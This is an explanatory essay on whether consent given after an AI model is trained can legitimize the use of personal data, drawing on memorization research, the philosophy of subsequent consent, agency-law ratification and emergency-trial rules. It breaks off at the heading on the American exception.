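# Consent after training: whether later permission can legitimize the use of personal data in AI models

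## What happens to personal data in training?

Consent after training is permission to use a person's data in an AI model that a developer has already trained. Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name, an email address or a remark about their health posted under a recognizable username. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them largely on text from the public web, without having asked most of the people who appear in it. Many developers now offer an opt-out, which means they use the data unless the person says no, and some have paid settlements.

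In some emergency medicine trials, doctors enroll patients who are unable to respond and, under strict rules, seek consent as soon as possible afterwards. This is called deferred consent. Whether asking for consent after training makes sense for AI depends partly on what training does to a piece of text and how much of that anyone can reverse.

### One forum post, from website to weights

In 2015 Nora Petrie, an invented person, wrote on a forum for kidney patients about starting dialysis. She signed the post with her name, town and email address.

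The first step is collecting the data. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, runs a program that visits public web pages and stores copies in a free archive. Many AI datasets start from this archive. According to Press Gazette, the New York Times said in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI that Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for the model GPT-3. Before the crawler arrives, Nora can keep her post out of the archive simply by deleting it. The forum's operator can also list the page in robots.txt, a file of addresses that crawlers should skip, but Nora doesn't control that file.

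Deleting a web page does not remove the copy already in Common Crawl's archive. The foundation's executive director wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) that it cannot edit its published archive files without breaking their integrity. On request, it excludes an address from later crawls and hides it from its public search tools. Skrenta was replying to an article in The Atlantic. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, the article's reporter had found no content file with a modification date after 2016.

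Next, a dataset curator extracts usable text from the archive, removes duplicates and junk, and sometimes masks personal details. Removing Nora's post at this stage means deleting one entry, but that entry is hard to find. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran automatic detectors over the Pile, a large open collection of training text. The detectors flagged about 1.28 million strings as US phone numbers, but after hand-checking a sample, the researchers estimated that only about 280,000 were real. They also estimated that the Pile contained about 12.6 million genuine email addresses.

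Filters also miss personal data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, a web-scraped set of 12.8 billion images with captions. It estimated that the dataset's face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million images of real faces, and that at least 136,000 images showed résumés. Users had downloaded CommonPool and its sister datasets 2.2 million times, and a correction to the master copy does not change those downloads or the models trained on them. The distributors of LAION-5B, a similar dataset, withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. By then, developers had trained image generators on it, including Stable Diffusion.

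Training uses text to adjust a language model's weights. The model is in effect a very large formula, and the weights are the numbers in it that determine its outputs. The larger version of Olmo 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion weights. The training program cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then shifts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats the process with the next batch of text.

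Nora's post takes only a moment to go through this process, alongside many other texts. If it is 200 tokens long, it makes up about one part in 27 billion of the 5.5 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main training phase.

A developer who learns of her objection during training can go back to a version of the weights saved before the model trained on the post, but loses the work done since. After training ends, the sure remedy is to train again without the post. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that training their model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialized chips, or $2.75 million at rental rates. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the electricity for the main phase alone at 1,423 megawatt-hours. Qwen 3, a Chinese model of the same size, used about six times as much text, and the cost of a rerun grows with the amount of text. However, one rerun could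 leave out the data of thousands of objectors at once, so each additional refusal adds very little to the cost. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, try to change the finished model so that it no longer reflects chosen data.

A developer's options after release depend on who holds the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers and sells access can add an output filter, which blocks certain answers without changing the weights. It can also withdraw the model, but it would lose business and break its customers' services.

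Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller body of text to adapt it to some purpose. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that training on new material can make personal data from earlier material easier to extract. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an older model, on text containing email addresses that each appeared once, and tested it at regular intervals. Some addresses that they could not extract at first became extractable after the model had trained on similar ones. Such cases made up as much as a third of the memorization they measured. The researchers then took 177 of these addresses, deleted overlapping text from the later material and repeated the training step, after which only 10 were still extractable. They also found that removing one person's address from training could expose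 another person's.

A developer can undo fine-tuning fairly cheaply by returning to the earlier weights, but those already reflect Nora's post.

Once other people have copies of a model's weights, the developer loses most of its remaining options for dealing with personal data in the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as the Allen Institute did with Olmo 3, along with its intermediate versions and training data. A developer can take down its own copy and publish a corrected one, but it has no technical means of recalling the copies on other people's machines, and anyone who runs one can leave out the output filter.

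### Memorization

Memorization is a model's capacity to reproduce specific pieces of its training data. Researchers usually test for it by extraction: they give the model a prompt, often the words that came just before the target in the training text, and see whether the rest follows. The chance of getting a whole passage is a product of many smaller chances:

P(passage) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

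and so on to the last token. Training on a passage can push this product far above what it would otherwise have been. Even so, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, point out, a model can memorize a passage that no prompt reliably brings out.

A capable model can also guess the right text, so a correct completion doesn't prove memorization. When Cooper and colleagues had the model OLMo 2 complete passages from Wikipedia, it produced the right ten-token ending about 24% as often for articles outside its training data as for articles in it. A fair test for memorization therefore needs a comparison with similar text that the model never saw.

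*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) built that comparison into the training. The researchers wrote biographies of invented people from a template with nine attributes, including birthplace, university, birthday and email address. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training text. All the inserted material, which included book passages and test questions, made up 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus. To simulate an attack, the researchers gave the model part of a biography and had it pick or write a missing detail.

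When a biography appeared 16 times in that corpus, a model with 8 billion weights gave the right detail nearly every time if the attacker already had most of the biography. The success rate fell sharply when the attacker had only the person's name.

In another test, with a corpus five times larger, the researchers tried to tell which biographies had been in the training text. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen biography from the training text above one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For biographies that appeared once, four methods scored between 0.52 and 0.57. At 16 copies they scored 0.87 to 0.90, and at 64 copies almost exactly 1. Timing also mattered, since biographies inserted only during the first quarter of a smaller model's training left no measurable memorization at the end.

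These models are small by commercial standards, and Wei and colleagues treat their test results as lower bounds. Evidence on real people's data is mixed. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on real email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. Most successes came from prompts that nearly gave the answer away, for example by including the person's name or a fax number one digit off. Without such cues, the success rate fell close to zero. However, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that leading commercial models have reproduced thousands of words of the first Harry Potter book almost verbatim.

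The web contains many copies of a famous novel. A single forum post like Nora's probably can't be extracted from a model, unless other sites mirrored the forum or her email address appears in many places.

### Influence and stored copies

A stored copy of Nora's post has a specific location, so someone can find it, read it and delete it without changing the files around it.

Her post's influence on a model is the difference between the model's actual weights and those the same training would have produced without her post. To measure that difference exactly, a developer would have to repeat the training without the post. The difference is spread over a great many weights, which other people's texts also shaped, and nothing marks which part came from her post. In *SoK*, a survey of privacy techniques, Oualha (2025) writes that directly deleting one item from the weights is so hard because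 they are a complex mixture of the whole training set.

A post can influence a model that cannot output a word of it, and that influence can extend beyond the original wording. Wei and colleagues trained another model on paraphrased biographies and could still recover personal details from it. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, gave models the English text that precedes 4,695 real email addresses, and then machine translations of it. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, completed 329 addresses from the English and 195 from the French. The exact content still mattered a lot, since rewording the English prompts reduced successes on email addresses to between a quarter and a third. Some of the successes may also depend on cues of the kind that Luo and colleagues describe.

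Borkar and colleagues describe a model as memorizing attributes of its training data, from which it can in certain cases generate the original. They say expressly that they do not mean the model "contains" a copy of the data. Whether such a model itself contains personal data is a question for data protection law.

### What consent ordinarily does

Consent makes an act permissible when it would otherwise wrong the person. For example, a doctor does nothing wrong by examining a patient who consents, though the same examination without consent may be battery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone else doing a particular thing, under a particular description. A patient who agrees to a blood test has not thereby agreed to surgery.

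The usual requirements are these:

- capacity: the person is able to make the decision;
- information: the person has learned what matters for the choice, though philosophers dispute whether clear disclosure is enough when someone fails to understand it;
- voluntariness: nobody has coerced the person, which most philosophers take to mean, roughly, threatening to make someone seriously worse off unless they agree;
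- an expression of will: the person shows agreement outwardly, by a signature, a spoken yes or some other conduct.

Because consent attaches to a description, it matters what a late request describes. Suppose a developer trained a model in 2024 and writes to Nora in 2026. The letter could concern:

- the training already done, an event that ended in 2024;
- the continued keeping and use of the trained model, which goes on every day and which the developer could stop by withdrawing or replacing it;
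- future training, which has not happened yet and from which the developer could still leave her post out, if it can find it.

Nora might accept that the current model stays in service but refuse to let her post be used to train the next one. A box marked "I agree to the use of my data for AI" would not record both choices.

Nora might also not reply, which could mean that she agrees, that she does not care or that the letter never reached her. Silence sometimes expresses consent because both people know the convention, as when a patient holds still for a nurse with a syringe. Where no such convention exists, some ethicists speak of presumed consent. Defenders of opt-out policies in medicine argue that presuming consent respects people's control as long as opting out is easy, while critics call the presumption a fiction. The term can also mean only that the person would have agreed if asked,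 which is a prediction about Nora rather than an act of hers. Hong and colleagues note that opting out of datasets is difficult in practice because people must first know that their data are there, and then find and remove them.

Accepting payment is a separate act from consenting. Nora might accept a settlement payment and sign a release, a promise not to pursue specified legal claims, while still believing that the developer should not have used her post. Payment can also accompany real consent, though medical ethics warns of undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it clouds the person's judgment. If Nora cashes a check, the developer knows that she wanted the money, but it would have to read what she signed to know whether she also gave permission, and for what.

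## Can anyone consent to what has already been done?

Suppose Nora answers the developer's letter by clearly agreeing that it was fine to train on her post in 2024. She understands what the developer did, nobody has pressed her, and she signs her name. Her answer would meet every usual requirement of consent if it had come before the training. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether subsequent consent, which comes after the act it concerns, can make that act permissible. Those who doubt it think someone who agrees afterward is doing something else, such as forgiving the act or ending a dispute about it.

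### A parent's wager

The debate began with paternalism, which means interfering with a person's freedom for that person's own good. In *Paternalism* (1972), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin asked what entitles parents to overrule their children. He answered that children lack some of the abilities needed for a fully rational decision, but he also set a limit on parents' power. A parent who restricts a child makes a wager that the child will later see the restriction as wise. Dworkin called this "future-oriented consent".

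Dworkin took the idea no further. His example for adults was Odysseus, who consents beforehand by ordering his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when the Sirens' song makes him beg for release. For rules that the people affected have not requested, such as compulsory seat belts, Dworkin asked what fully rational people would accept as insurance against their own mistakes. That test does not depend on anyone's actual approval, before or after the fact.

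Rosemary Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) bases a test for all justified paternalism on actual consent. Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979) quotes her central condition. The person may consent explicitly, before or after the interference. It is also enough if she is afterwards disposed to consent, either when someone asks her or when she learns a relevant fact. Because this disposition is enough, Nora could count as consenting without ever hearing from the developer.

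Dworkin and Carter both wrote about acts done mainly to benefit the person affected. The developer trained on Nora's post to build a product and probably didn't know she existed. A defense of consent after training therefore has to explain why later consent can legitimize even an act that served someone else's purposes.

### Objections from rights, theft and chance

Van De Veer objected that a person has a right until she gives it up. If Nora had a right in 2024 that nobody use her post without asking, the developer violated it then, and it is hard to see how her 2026 letter could remove that right retroactively. Chwang, whose *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009) is the fullest reply to him, reports that Van De Veer found the idea of subsequent consent "surpassingly mysterious" and wondered whether it required causes that work backward in time. Peter Gardner, who wrote about consent in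 education, similarly worried that the word "consent", like "permission", applies only to what is happening or is going to happen.

Another critic, Tziporah Kasachkoff, used the example of theft. If someone steals her property and she later approves, her approval doesn't turn the theft into borrowing. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, repeats the example and explains that rights of this kind make certain acts wrong unless the holder agrees, which gives her some control over what other people do. If later consent counted, nobody could tell at the time of the act whether the right prohibited it. Gunderson concludes that so-called subsequent consent is something more like forgiveness or approval.

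There are two further objections to relying on later consent. First, the person might die before giving it. Van De Veer, in a later book, imagined her being struck by lightning or hit by a car, so that the permissibility of the act would depend on luck. Second, she might approve, regret her approval and then approve again. Kasachkoff asked whether there is any limit to how often such changes of mind can alter the moral judgment of a past act.

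### Consent as not minding

Chwang answers each objection by arguing that prior consent, which everyone accepts, faces the same difficulty. For example, critics point out that people remember the past too favorably and so approve of it too easily. Chwang replies that people also view the future too favorably when they consent in advance. The problem is deciding on a partial view of the facts, which can happen at any time.

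Chwang's answer to the charge of incoherence starts with what consent is. Dworkin had written about what a child will come to welcome, Carter had written about approval, and critics had taken subsequent consent to mean gratitude. Chwang thinks this is a mistake, because people can consent to things they don't want. For example, a diner may agree to go to a friend's favorite restaurant while still preferring her own, because she might eat alone if she insisted.

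People can also be glad of something without consenting to it. Chwang imagines a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river. Neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. The owner can be glad it happened and still demand payment for the soaked belongings. In Van De Veer's example, a gang knocks out a traveler, who misses his plane, and the plane then explodes. He too can be thankful and still think the gang wronged him.

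Chwang thinks that consenting to an act involves not minding it. A person who doesn't mind an act gives up her right to press charges or demand compensation for it. She can take that attitude before or after the act, so later consent doesn't require anything to travel back in time. Chwang leaves open whether she must also express the attitude. He adds in a note that having no attitude is different from not minding, so even on his account Nora has not consented if she never thinks about the matter.

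In Chwang's clearest example, a graduate student cited a draft of the article in a dissertation and asked him for permission afterwards. Chwang had no particular wish for the student to cite it, but he told the student he didn't mind. This is much closer to AI training than surgery or child-rearing is, since one person used another's text without asking and the author accepted it afterwards.

### Consent, gratitude, forgiveness and waiver

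Chwang's reply settled things with the student. Whether it made the citation permissible all along is harder to say. Chwang considers calling the attitude forgiveness but isn't sure that the word fits, because a man might forgive his brother's betrayal and still take him to court. A fourth possibility is waiver, which means giving up a claim. The four can come apart:

| Response | What the person does | How it differs from the others |
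|---|---|---|
| Consent | Permits a particular act | The diner consents to a restaurant she doesn't want |
| Gratitude | Welcomes what happened | The bag's owner is glad and still demands payment |
| Forgiveness | Stops holding a wrong against someone | It presupposes a wrong; whether the forgiver can still sue is disputed |
| Waiver | Gives up a claim | Someone can drop a claim because suing costs too much, and stay angry |

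A waiver gives up compensation, and people waive claims for many reasons unrelated to whether the act was acceptable. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, makes this point against Chwang. In her example, a patient with a broken nose agrees to a repair and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting who will like the results, does the cosmetic work anyway. The patient loves his new nose and doesn't press charges. Sun holds that the surgeon still seriously wronged him.

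Chwang could reply that this patient's gratitude confuses the case. That reply doesn't work for Sun's second version, in which the patient wakes up upset, though not enough to press charges, and stops minding after a few years. On Chwang's account, the surgeon then did nothing wrong. Sun finds this implausible, and it does seem odd that fading anger could make an unwanted operation permissible.

A defender could still limit subsequent consent to cases where the person had not refused beforehand. That would exclude the patient, who had refused, and include Nora, who, like Chwang with his draft, had said neither yes nor no because nobody asked her. But the timing still matters. If the developer had asked in 2023 and she had said yes, she would never have had a complaint. When she says in 2026 that she won't seek compensation, she gives up a claim she could have pursued the day before. That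 describes a waiver well, but Chwang needs a further argument to show that it also makes the training permissible.

### Acting on a forecast

Nora had not yet answered when the developer trained its model, so the developer could at most predict her answer. Chwang addresses this problem in his reply to the lightning objection, where he distinguishes two ways of judging an act.

On the factual reading, whether an act is permissible depends on how things really are, while on the evidential reading it depends on what the person acting could reasonably expect. Suppose someone rescues a drowning child who grows up to be a mass murderer. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the good they do, will call the rescue wrong on the factual reading and right on the evidential one.

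Chwang then applies both readings to a surgeon. The patient refuses an operation, but someone maliciously deceives the surgeon into believing that she agreed. The surgeon acts impermissibly on the factual reading, because the patient did not consent, but does nothing wrong on the evidential reading. The same holds when someone acts on a well-founded forecast that a person will consent, and lightning kills her before she can. Bad luck can therefore undermine both earlier and later consent on the factual reading, and neither on the evidential reading. Van De Veer's objection works only if he judges later consent factually and earlier consent evidentially.

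This answers the point about luck, but each reading causes trouble for a developer that seeks permission late. Chwang accepts that on the evidential reading, "strictly speaking, consent conveys no power at all", because the justified expectation of consent is what makes the act permissible. The letter therefore can't change whether the training was permissible. If the developer reasonably expected Nora's yes in 2024, the training was permissible even if she says no in 2026. If it had no good reason to expect a yes, getting one later doesn't make the training permissible.

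On the factual reading, Nora's answer does matter. But that means the developer trained its model without knowing whether it was wronging her, and if she says no, it did wrong her. Chwang compares the case to a bank loan, which a person can get today because they will repay it later. The bank, however, chooses to take the risk and loses money if its forecast is wrong. Here the developer made the forecast, and if it was wrong, Nora's post is in the model anyway.

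The two kinds of consent also differ in how much control they leave to the person. If Nora has to agree first, the developer can't train on her data until she says yes. If the developer may act on a forecast, training can go ahead without her answer, and she can object only afterwards, if she finds out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists non-domination, roughly the idea that nobody should be at the mercy of another's will, among the main arguments for informed consent. If others may use people's data whenever they feel confident of approval, those people depend on the users' judgment, even when it is correct. This is Gunderson's point about weak protection. Chwang's comparison with the deceived surgeon doesn't answer it, because the patient in that case loses control through fraud, whereas a rule that allowed acting on forecasts would deny her control even when everyone was honest.

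Chwang illustrates a good forecast of consent with John Stuart Mill's unsafe bridge. A man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is dangerous, and there is no time to warn him. An officer may seize him, and Chwang explains this by the consent that the man will surely give afterwards. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* explains it instead by the man's ignorance, which justifies a temporary restriction only when there is no time for a warning. This fits the example better, because if expected consent were enough, the officer could seize the man even with plenty of time to shout, provided he was someone who wouldn't mind. Under Mill's condition, the forecast can replace asking only when asking is impossible. Emergency medicine, which Chwang names as a reason for reviving subsequent consent, imposes a similar condition.

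Chwang concedes that forecasts of later consent may be much less reliable than evidence of earlier consent. He thinks this affects only how often an expectation of later consent is strong enough to act on, and he doesn't say how strong it has to be.

### When the answers conflict

Chwang points out that Kasachkoff's question about repeated changes of mind also arises before the act. A patient can say yes and no several times on the way to the operating room. Doctors can't simply follow her last answer, since she may have been sober yesterday and drunk a minute ago. Joel Feinberg, another philosopher of paternalism, suggested following the most voluntary decision. Chwang finds counterexamples to that as well, and leaves the problem unsolved for consent given before or after the act.

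*Fickle consent* (Dougherty, 2013) defends a firmer rule for future acts. Outside binding contracts, a present refusal from someone in a suitable state of mind outweighs earlier consent. In Dougherty's example, Alfred has asked for a pierced ear but loses his nerve on the day, as he always does, and he always wishes afterwards that he hadn't. It would still be wrong to pierce his ear today, even though he agreed earlier and will predictably say later that the piercing would have been fine.

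Dougherty argues that respect for Alfred's autonomy doesn't explain this by itself, because the earlier decision was also Alfred's. Dougherty's explanation is based on which rule serves people best. Being able to withdraw consent protects people who have agreed to something foolish. Present consent is also easy to check by asking, while memories of past consent are unreliable and leave room for excuses. A rule that gave weight to future consent would often be hard to follow, because people are bad at predicting the future. Dougherty presents this as part of an explanation, which also needs a wider moral theory according to which useful rules are binding.

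The point that checking is easy holds best for acts that touch someone's body, because the person is present. A developer working from a web archive can't simply ask Nora. But a developer that can't find her also knows very little about her, so it can't predict her answer reliably.

A person's later view does sometimes take priority over her earlier one. According to Chwang, the philosopher John Davis denies that respecting autonomy always means following what a person wants at the moment. A patient with advancing dementia may once have decided that her earlier wishes should govern her care, and a grown child may conclude that her parents were right to ignore what she wanted at six. In both cases, the person is better able to judge when she decides which of her conflicting wishes should prevail. But Nora was as competent in 2024 as she is in 2026. Nobody had asked her about the training,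 and she had no earlier wish about it for a later one to overrule.

Someone who acts first and asks for consent later can also influence the answer. Chwang considers a scientist who brainwashes people into approving of what was done to them. He replies that brainwashing would invalidate prior consent too, because it bypasses the person's reasoning, and that parents can instill their values in a child without brainwashing the child. He leaves open where legitimate influence ends. A developer chooses the timing and wording of its request whether it asks before or after training. If it asks afterward, however, Nora may already use its chatbot in her daily work, which could make her more inclined to say yes.

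In the gravest case critics raise, a man rapes women who refuse sex, justifiably confident that none of them will object afterwards. Chwang first suggests that readers imagine women who come to welcome the encounter, and says that if a woman merely didn't mind it afterwards, the man was arguably permitted to act. Few readers are likely to accept that. In his second reply, Chwang grants that the man acts wrongly and explains this by a special rule for sex, under which refusal usually outweighs consent from any other time. The same rule covers a woman who agreed yesterday and refuses today.

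That explanation is sound, but Sun's surgeon example shows that it can't be limited to sex. Refusal at the time seems to outweigh later approval at least wherever someone's body is at stake. Sun limits her argument to the body and allows that consent about property may work differently, since a gift, for instance, is permission that the giver can't take back. Nora's forum post about dialysis isn't part of her body, and it isn't quite her property either, so the debate about subsequent consent doesn't settle how much protection it should have. Still, the sensitivity of what she wrote is a reason to ask for more than a bare forecast.

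### Ratification: approval that does reach back

Agency law allows approval to take effect retroactively. An agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. If an agent goes beyond what the principal authorized, for example by signing a contract without permission, the principal can ratify the act afterward. Deborah DeMott explains in *Ratification* that the principal is then bound as if the agent had had authority at the time. DeMott was responsible for drafting the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law.

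Courts can do this without backward causation because they decide what legal consequences follow from the agent's act and can attach new ones later. They also require that the principal know all the material facts and that the approval identify the conduct it covers. In a Colorado case that DeMott describes, a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client recovered the same amount from the state bar's fund for such cases. The insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by taking the money. The court refused to treat this as clear ratification without more facts, because nothing the client had signed for the fund stated that he was ratifying the settlement.

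Silence rarely counts as consent to what an agent has already done, but it may if the two sides' past dealings give it that meaning or if the principal keeps the benefit. A developer might therefore argue that Nora accepted the benefits of training by using its chatbot. But DeMott notes that a principal may have an independent claim to the benefit, and a paying customer has one.

Other rules protect the third party, who dealt with the agent in the belief that the principal was bound. Without them, the principal could watch the market and ratify only if the deal turned out well. In most legal systems the principal can't ratify only the favorable parts of a contract. American law lets the third party withdraw before ratification, while in English law a later ratification overrides the withdrawal. In Germany the third party can ask the principal to decide, and two weeks without an answer counts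 as a refusal. Lawmakers thus decide how far back approval reaches, and they limit it where it would be unfair to others. Similar care would be needed if Nora's post also described her sister's illness, because Nora can't approve the use of her sister's data.

Ratification normally releases the agent from the principal's claims, but American law makes an exception for a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss. In the Restatement's example, an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal can file a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what she can without releasing the agent. Nora could be in a similar position if she agrees to the use of her post only because the developer tells her it can't take the post out.

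Despite these parallels, ratification doesn't fit AI training directly. The UNC School of Government's *Agency* (2019), a model jury instruction for North Carolina, excludes cases in which someone acted on their own account with no suggestion that they were acting for another. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* reports a similar ruling, in which the court held that companies could not ratify text-message advertisements from a sender who was not acting as their agent. The developer never claimed to be training a model on Nora's behalf. Ratification still shows that people can design rules for approval after the fact, and that such rules require full information and a specific object. DeMott writes that an agent who exceeds their authority, even by mistake, breaches a duty to the principal. Ratification doesn't undo that breach, but it changes whether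 the principal can still hold the agent to account for it.

### What a late yes can cover

By saying yes, Nora can waive her complaint about the 2024 training and any claim that goes with it, which benefits both sides. Chwang has not shown that her consent also makes the training permissible, and on the evidential reading, Nora's answer does not affect whether it is.

Keeping and using the model is different because it continues after Nora answers. A yes in 2026 to the model's use in 2027 is ordinary prior consent, while a no is present dissent, which Dougherty's rule protects. The developer might appeal to Dougherty's exception for contracts, which allows consent to be binding when another party relies heavily on it and the person who gave it has little to lose. A landlord, for example, can't evict a tenant at will. But the landlord signed a lease before the tenant moved in, whereas the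 developer and its customers came to rely on the model before Nora had agreed to anything.

A person can agree to the continued use of her data in a model without approving the original training. Similarly, a homeowner who finds a path worn across her lawn may let the neighbors keep using it and still think they should have asked. Future training doesn't raise this problem if the developer asks before it starts and can act on the answer.

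### When most people would say yes

A developer might reply that it doesn't depend on Nora in particular. Suppose surveys showed that 95% of people wouldn't mind the use of their old forum posts, and that the developer trained on the posts of 10 million people. The developer could be 95% confident that any one of them, chosen at random, would later say yes, but it should also expect about 500,000 of them to refuse.

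These two expectations diverge quickly as the number of people grows. If each person is 95% likely to say yes, independently of the others, the chance that all of 100 people would say yes is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Chwang's examples involve one person on a bridge or one author of a draft, so a strong forecast that the person will consent is also a strong forecast that nobody will object. A developer training a model knows almost for certain that some of the people whose data it is using would refuse, though it doesn't know which ones. On the factual reading, it lacks the consent of each of those people. On the evidential reading, this knowledge counts too, because it is part of what the developer could reasonably expect.

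The other 9.5 million cannot make up for them either. Each person can waive only their own right, so a neighbor's consent no more permits using Nora's post than it would permit taking her kidney. A large majority in favor may show that a practice is useful or popular, and a developer can cite that as a reason to proceed without consent, but it would then have to defend overriding the people who object.

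## When may an emergency trial enroll patients before asking?

Mill's officer may seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. Doctors running emergency trials often have no time to ask for consent either, but they act only partly for the patient. They also want to find out which treatment works, which will mostly help other people. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom therefore let them enroll patients before asking only under conditions set by law.

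### A drug with a three-hour limit

Between 2005 and 2010, the CRASH-2 trial tested whether tranexamic acid, which slows the breakdown of blood clots, saves injured people who are bleeding. According to *Tranexamic acid and trauma-induced coagulopathy*, doctors in 274 hospitals in 40 countries enrolled, within eight hours of injury, 20,211 adults who were bleeding heavily or at risk of it. Each patient was randomly assigned to receive the drug or salt water. According to *Association of central capillary refill time with mortality in adult trauma patients*, doctors left out anyone they thought clearly should or clearly should not get the drug.

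Of the patients who got the drug, 14.5% died in hospital within four weeks, compared with 16.0% of the others. But the drug helped only if doctors gave it early. *Prehospital tranexamic acid for trauma victims* reports that when treatment began more than three hours after injury, 4.4% of patients on the drug bled to death, compared with 3.1% of those on salt water. *Effects of tranexamic acid on death, disability, vascular occlusive events* explains that outside evidence about timing led the organizers of CRASH-3, a later trial of the same drug for head injuries, to shorten their enrollment limit from eight hours to three.

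Roberts, Prieto-Merino and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of consent rituals on mortality in emergency care research*, argued that waiting for a relative's signature in such cases causes deaths. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Red tape for clinical trial consent can be lethal, experts say* (2011) gives their estimate that about one sixth of the patients in CRASH-2 missed the chance to benefit. The Lancet, which had published the letter, later printed several replies, including one from Epstein and Wilson (2011), and an answer in which Roberts and colleagues explained their reasoning. In CRASH-1, an earlier head-injury trial, obtaining consent delayed treatment by an average of 1.2 hours. With that delay, someone who reaches the hospital two hours after an accident gets tranexamic acid about three hours and 12 minutes after it, when the drug may do more harm than good. The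 one-sixth figure is calculated from this kind of delay and does not measure how many patients died.

In another of the replies, T. L. Zutlevics, who chaired a hospital ethics committee in Australia, objected that the argument relies on hindsight. Nobody knew during the trial that the drug worked. Roberts and colleagues answered that delay can also hide the effects of a harmful treatment. Doctors had given steroids to patients with head injuries for more than 30 years before CRASH-1 showed that early steroids increase deaths. This is a good answer about what a trial can discover, but it works less well for the individual patient, whom a delay would protect if the drug turned out to be dangerous.

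Roberts and colleagues went further and called it unethical to seek consent whenever the delay could weaken or obscure a treatment's effect, even if the patient is conscious and relatives are present. Epstein and Wilson agreed that emergency consent is often a ritual that fails to protect anyone's autonomy, but they opposed dropping it because drug companies could exploit the freedom. They wanted researchers to prove themselves trustworthy first. Roberts and colleagues replied that ethics committees should protect patients from bad trials, since seriously ill people and their distressed relatives cannot. The emergency rules give ethics committees much of that work but still require researchers to ask for consent whenever there is time.

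### The European Union's six conditions

The EU directive in force during CRASH-2 required consent from the patient or a legal representative before a drug trial could begin. Pattinson argues in *Emergency research and the interests of participants* that the directive's wording allowed no emergency exception, although ten member states had passed one. CRASH-2 could not take place in Germany. Christiane Druml and Ernst Singer, of a Vienna ethics committee, explained in their reply in The Lancet that insurers were reluctant to cover trials whose patients had not personally consented.

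The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) replaced the directive and added an express exception, Article 35. Suppose Tom Adler, an invented cyclist, arrives unconscious two hours after a truck hit him, at a hospital that is running a trial like CRASH-2. Under *Clinical trials in emergency situations*, as the article is titled, the investigator, the doctor in charge of the trial there, may enroll him before anyone has consented. The investigator must decide this at the time of the first intervention and follow the trial's protocol, the document that sets out its design. Six conditions must all hold:

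- **Urgency.** A sudden life-threatening or otherwise serious condition leaves Tom unable to receive information and consent beforehand.
- **Benefit.** Scientific grounds exist to expect that taking part could benefit Tom directly, through a measurable improvement in his health or suffering, or in the diagnosis of his condition.
- **No time for a representative.** The investigator can't inform Tom's legally designated representative and obtain consent within the therapeutic window, the period in which treatment can still work. National law determines who the representative is. If it is his wife and she is in the corridor, the investigator may have to ask her.
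- **No known objection.** The investigator certifies that they are not aware of any objection Tom has expressed. The article doesn't require a search for one.
- **A necessary emergency.** The trial concerns the condition that prevents Tom from consenting in time, and researchers could conduct it only in emergencies. They can't enroll him in an unrelated cholesterol study because he happens to be unconscious.
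- **Minimal risk and burden.** Taking part adds only minimal risk and burden compared with the standard treatment for his condition.

The benefit and risk conditions can conflict, since a drug strong enough to save Tom may also be strong enough to harm him. The investigator can judge the risk only on the evidence available at the time. CRASH-2 enrolled patients up to eight hours after injury, and the apparent danger of late treatment became known only from the trial's results.

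After the first intervention, the investigator must seek informed consent without undue delay and provide the information as soon as possible. If Tom counts as incapacitated under national law, the investigator asks his representative, as with a child. For any other patient, the investigator asks the patient or the representative, whichever is sooner. If the representative agrees first, the investigator must also get the patient's own consent once the patient can give it. The article explicitly requires that second step only for patients who are neither incapacitated nor minors, so whether the investigator must later ask Tom himself could depend on how national law classifies him.

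In each case, the consent is for continuing to take part. If the trial team gives Tom the drug on Monday and he signs on Thursday, he permits what happens from Thursday on. If he refuses, the investigator must tell him that he can object to the use of his trial data.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act that would amend much of the Regulation. The Council of the European Union's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act* (2026) shows no proposed changes to Article 35, which covers emergency trials. However, a new article would allow regulatory sandboxes, through which the Commission could let selected trials temporarily depart from ordinary rules, including those on informed consent. Each sandbox would need safeguards for participants' safety and fundamental rights.

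### The American exception

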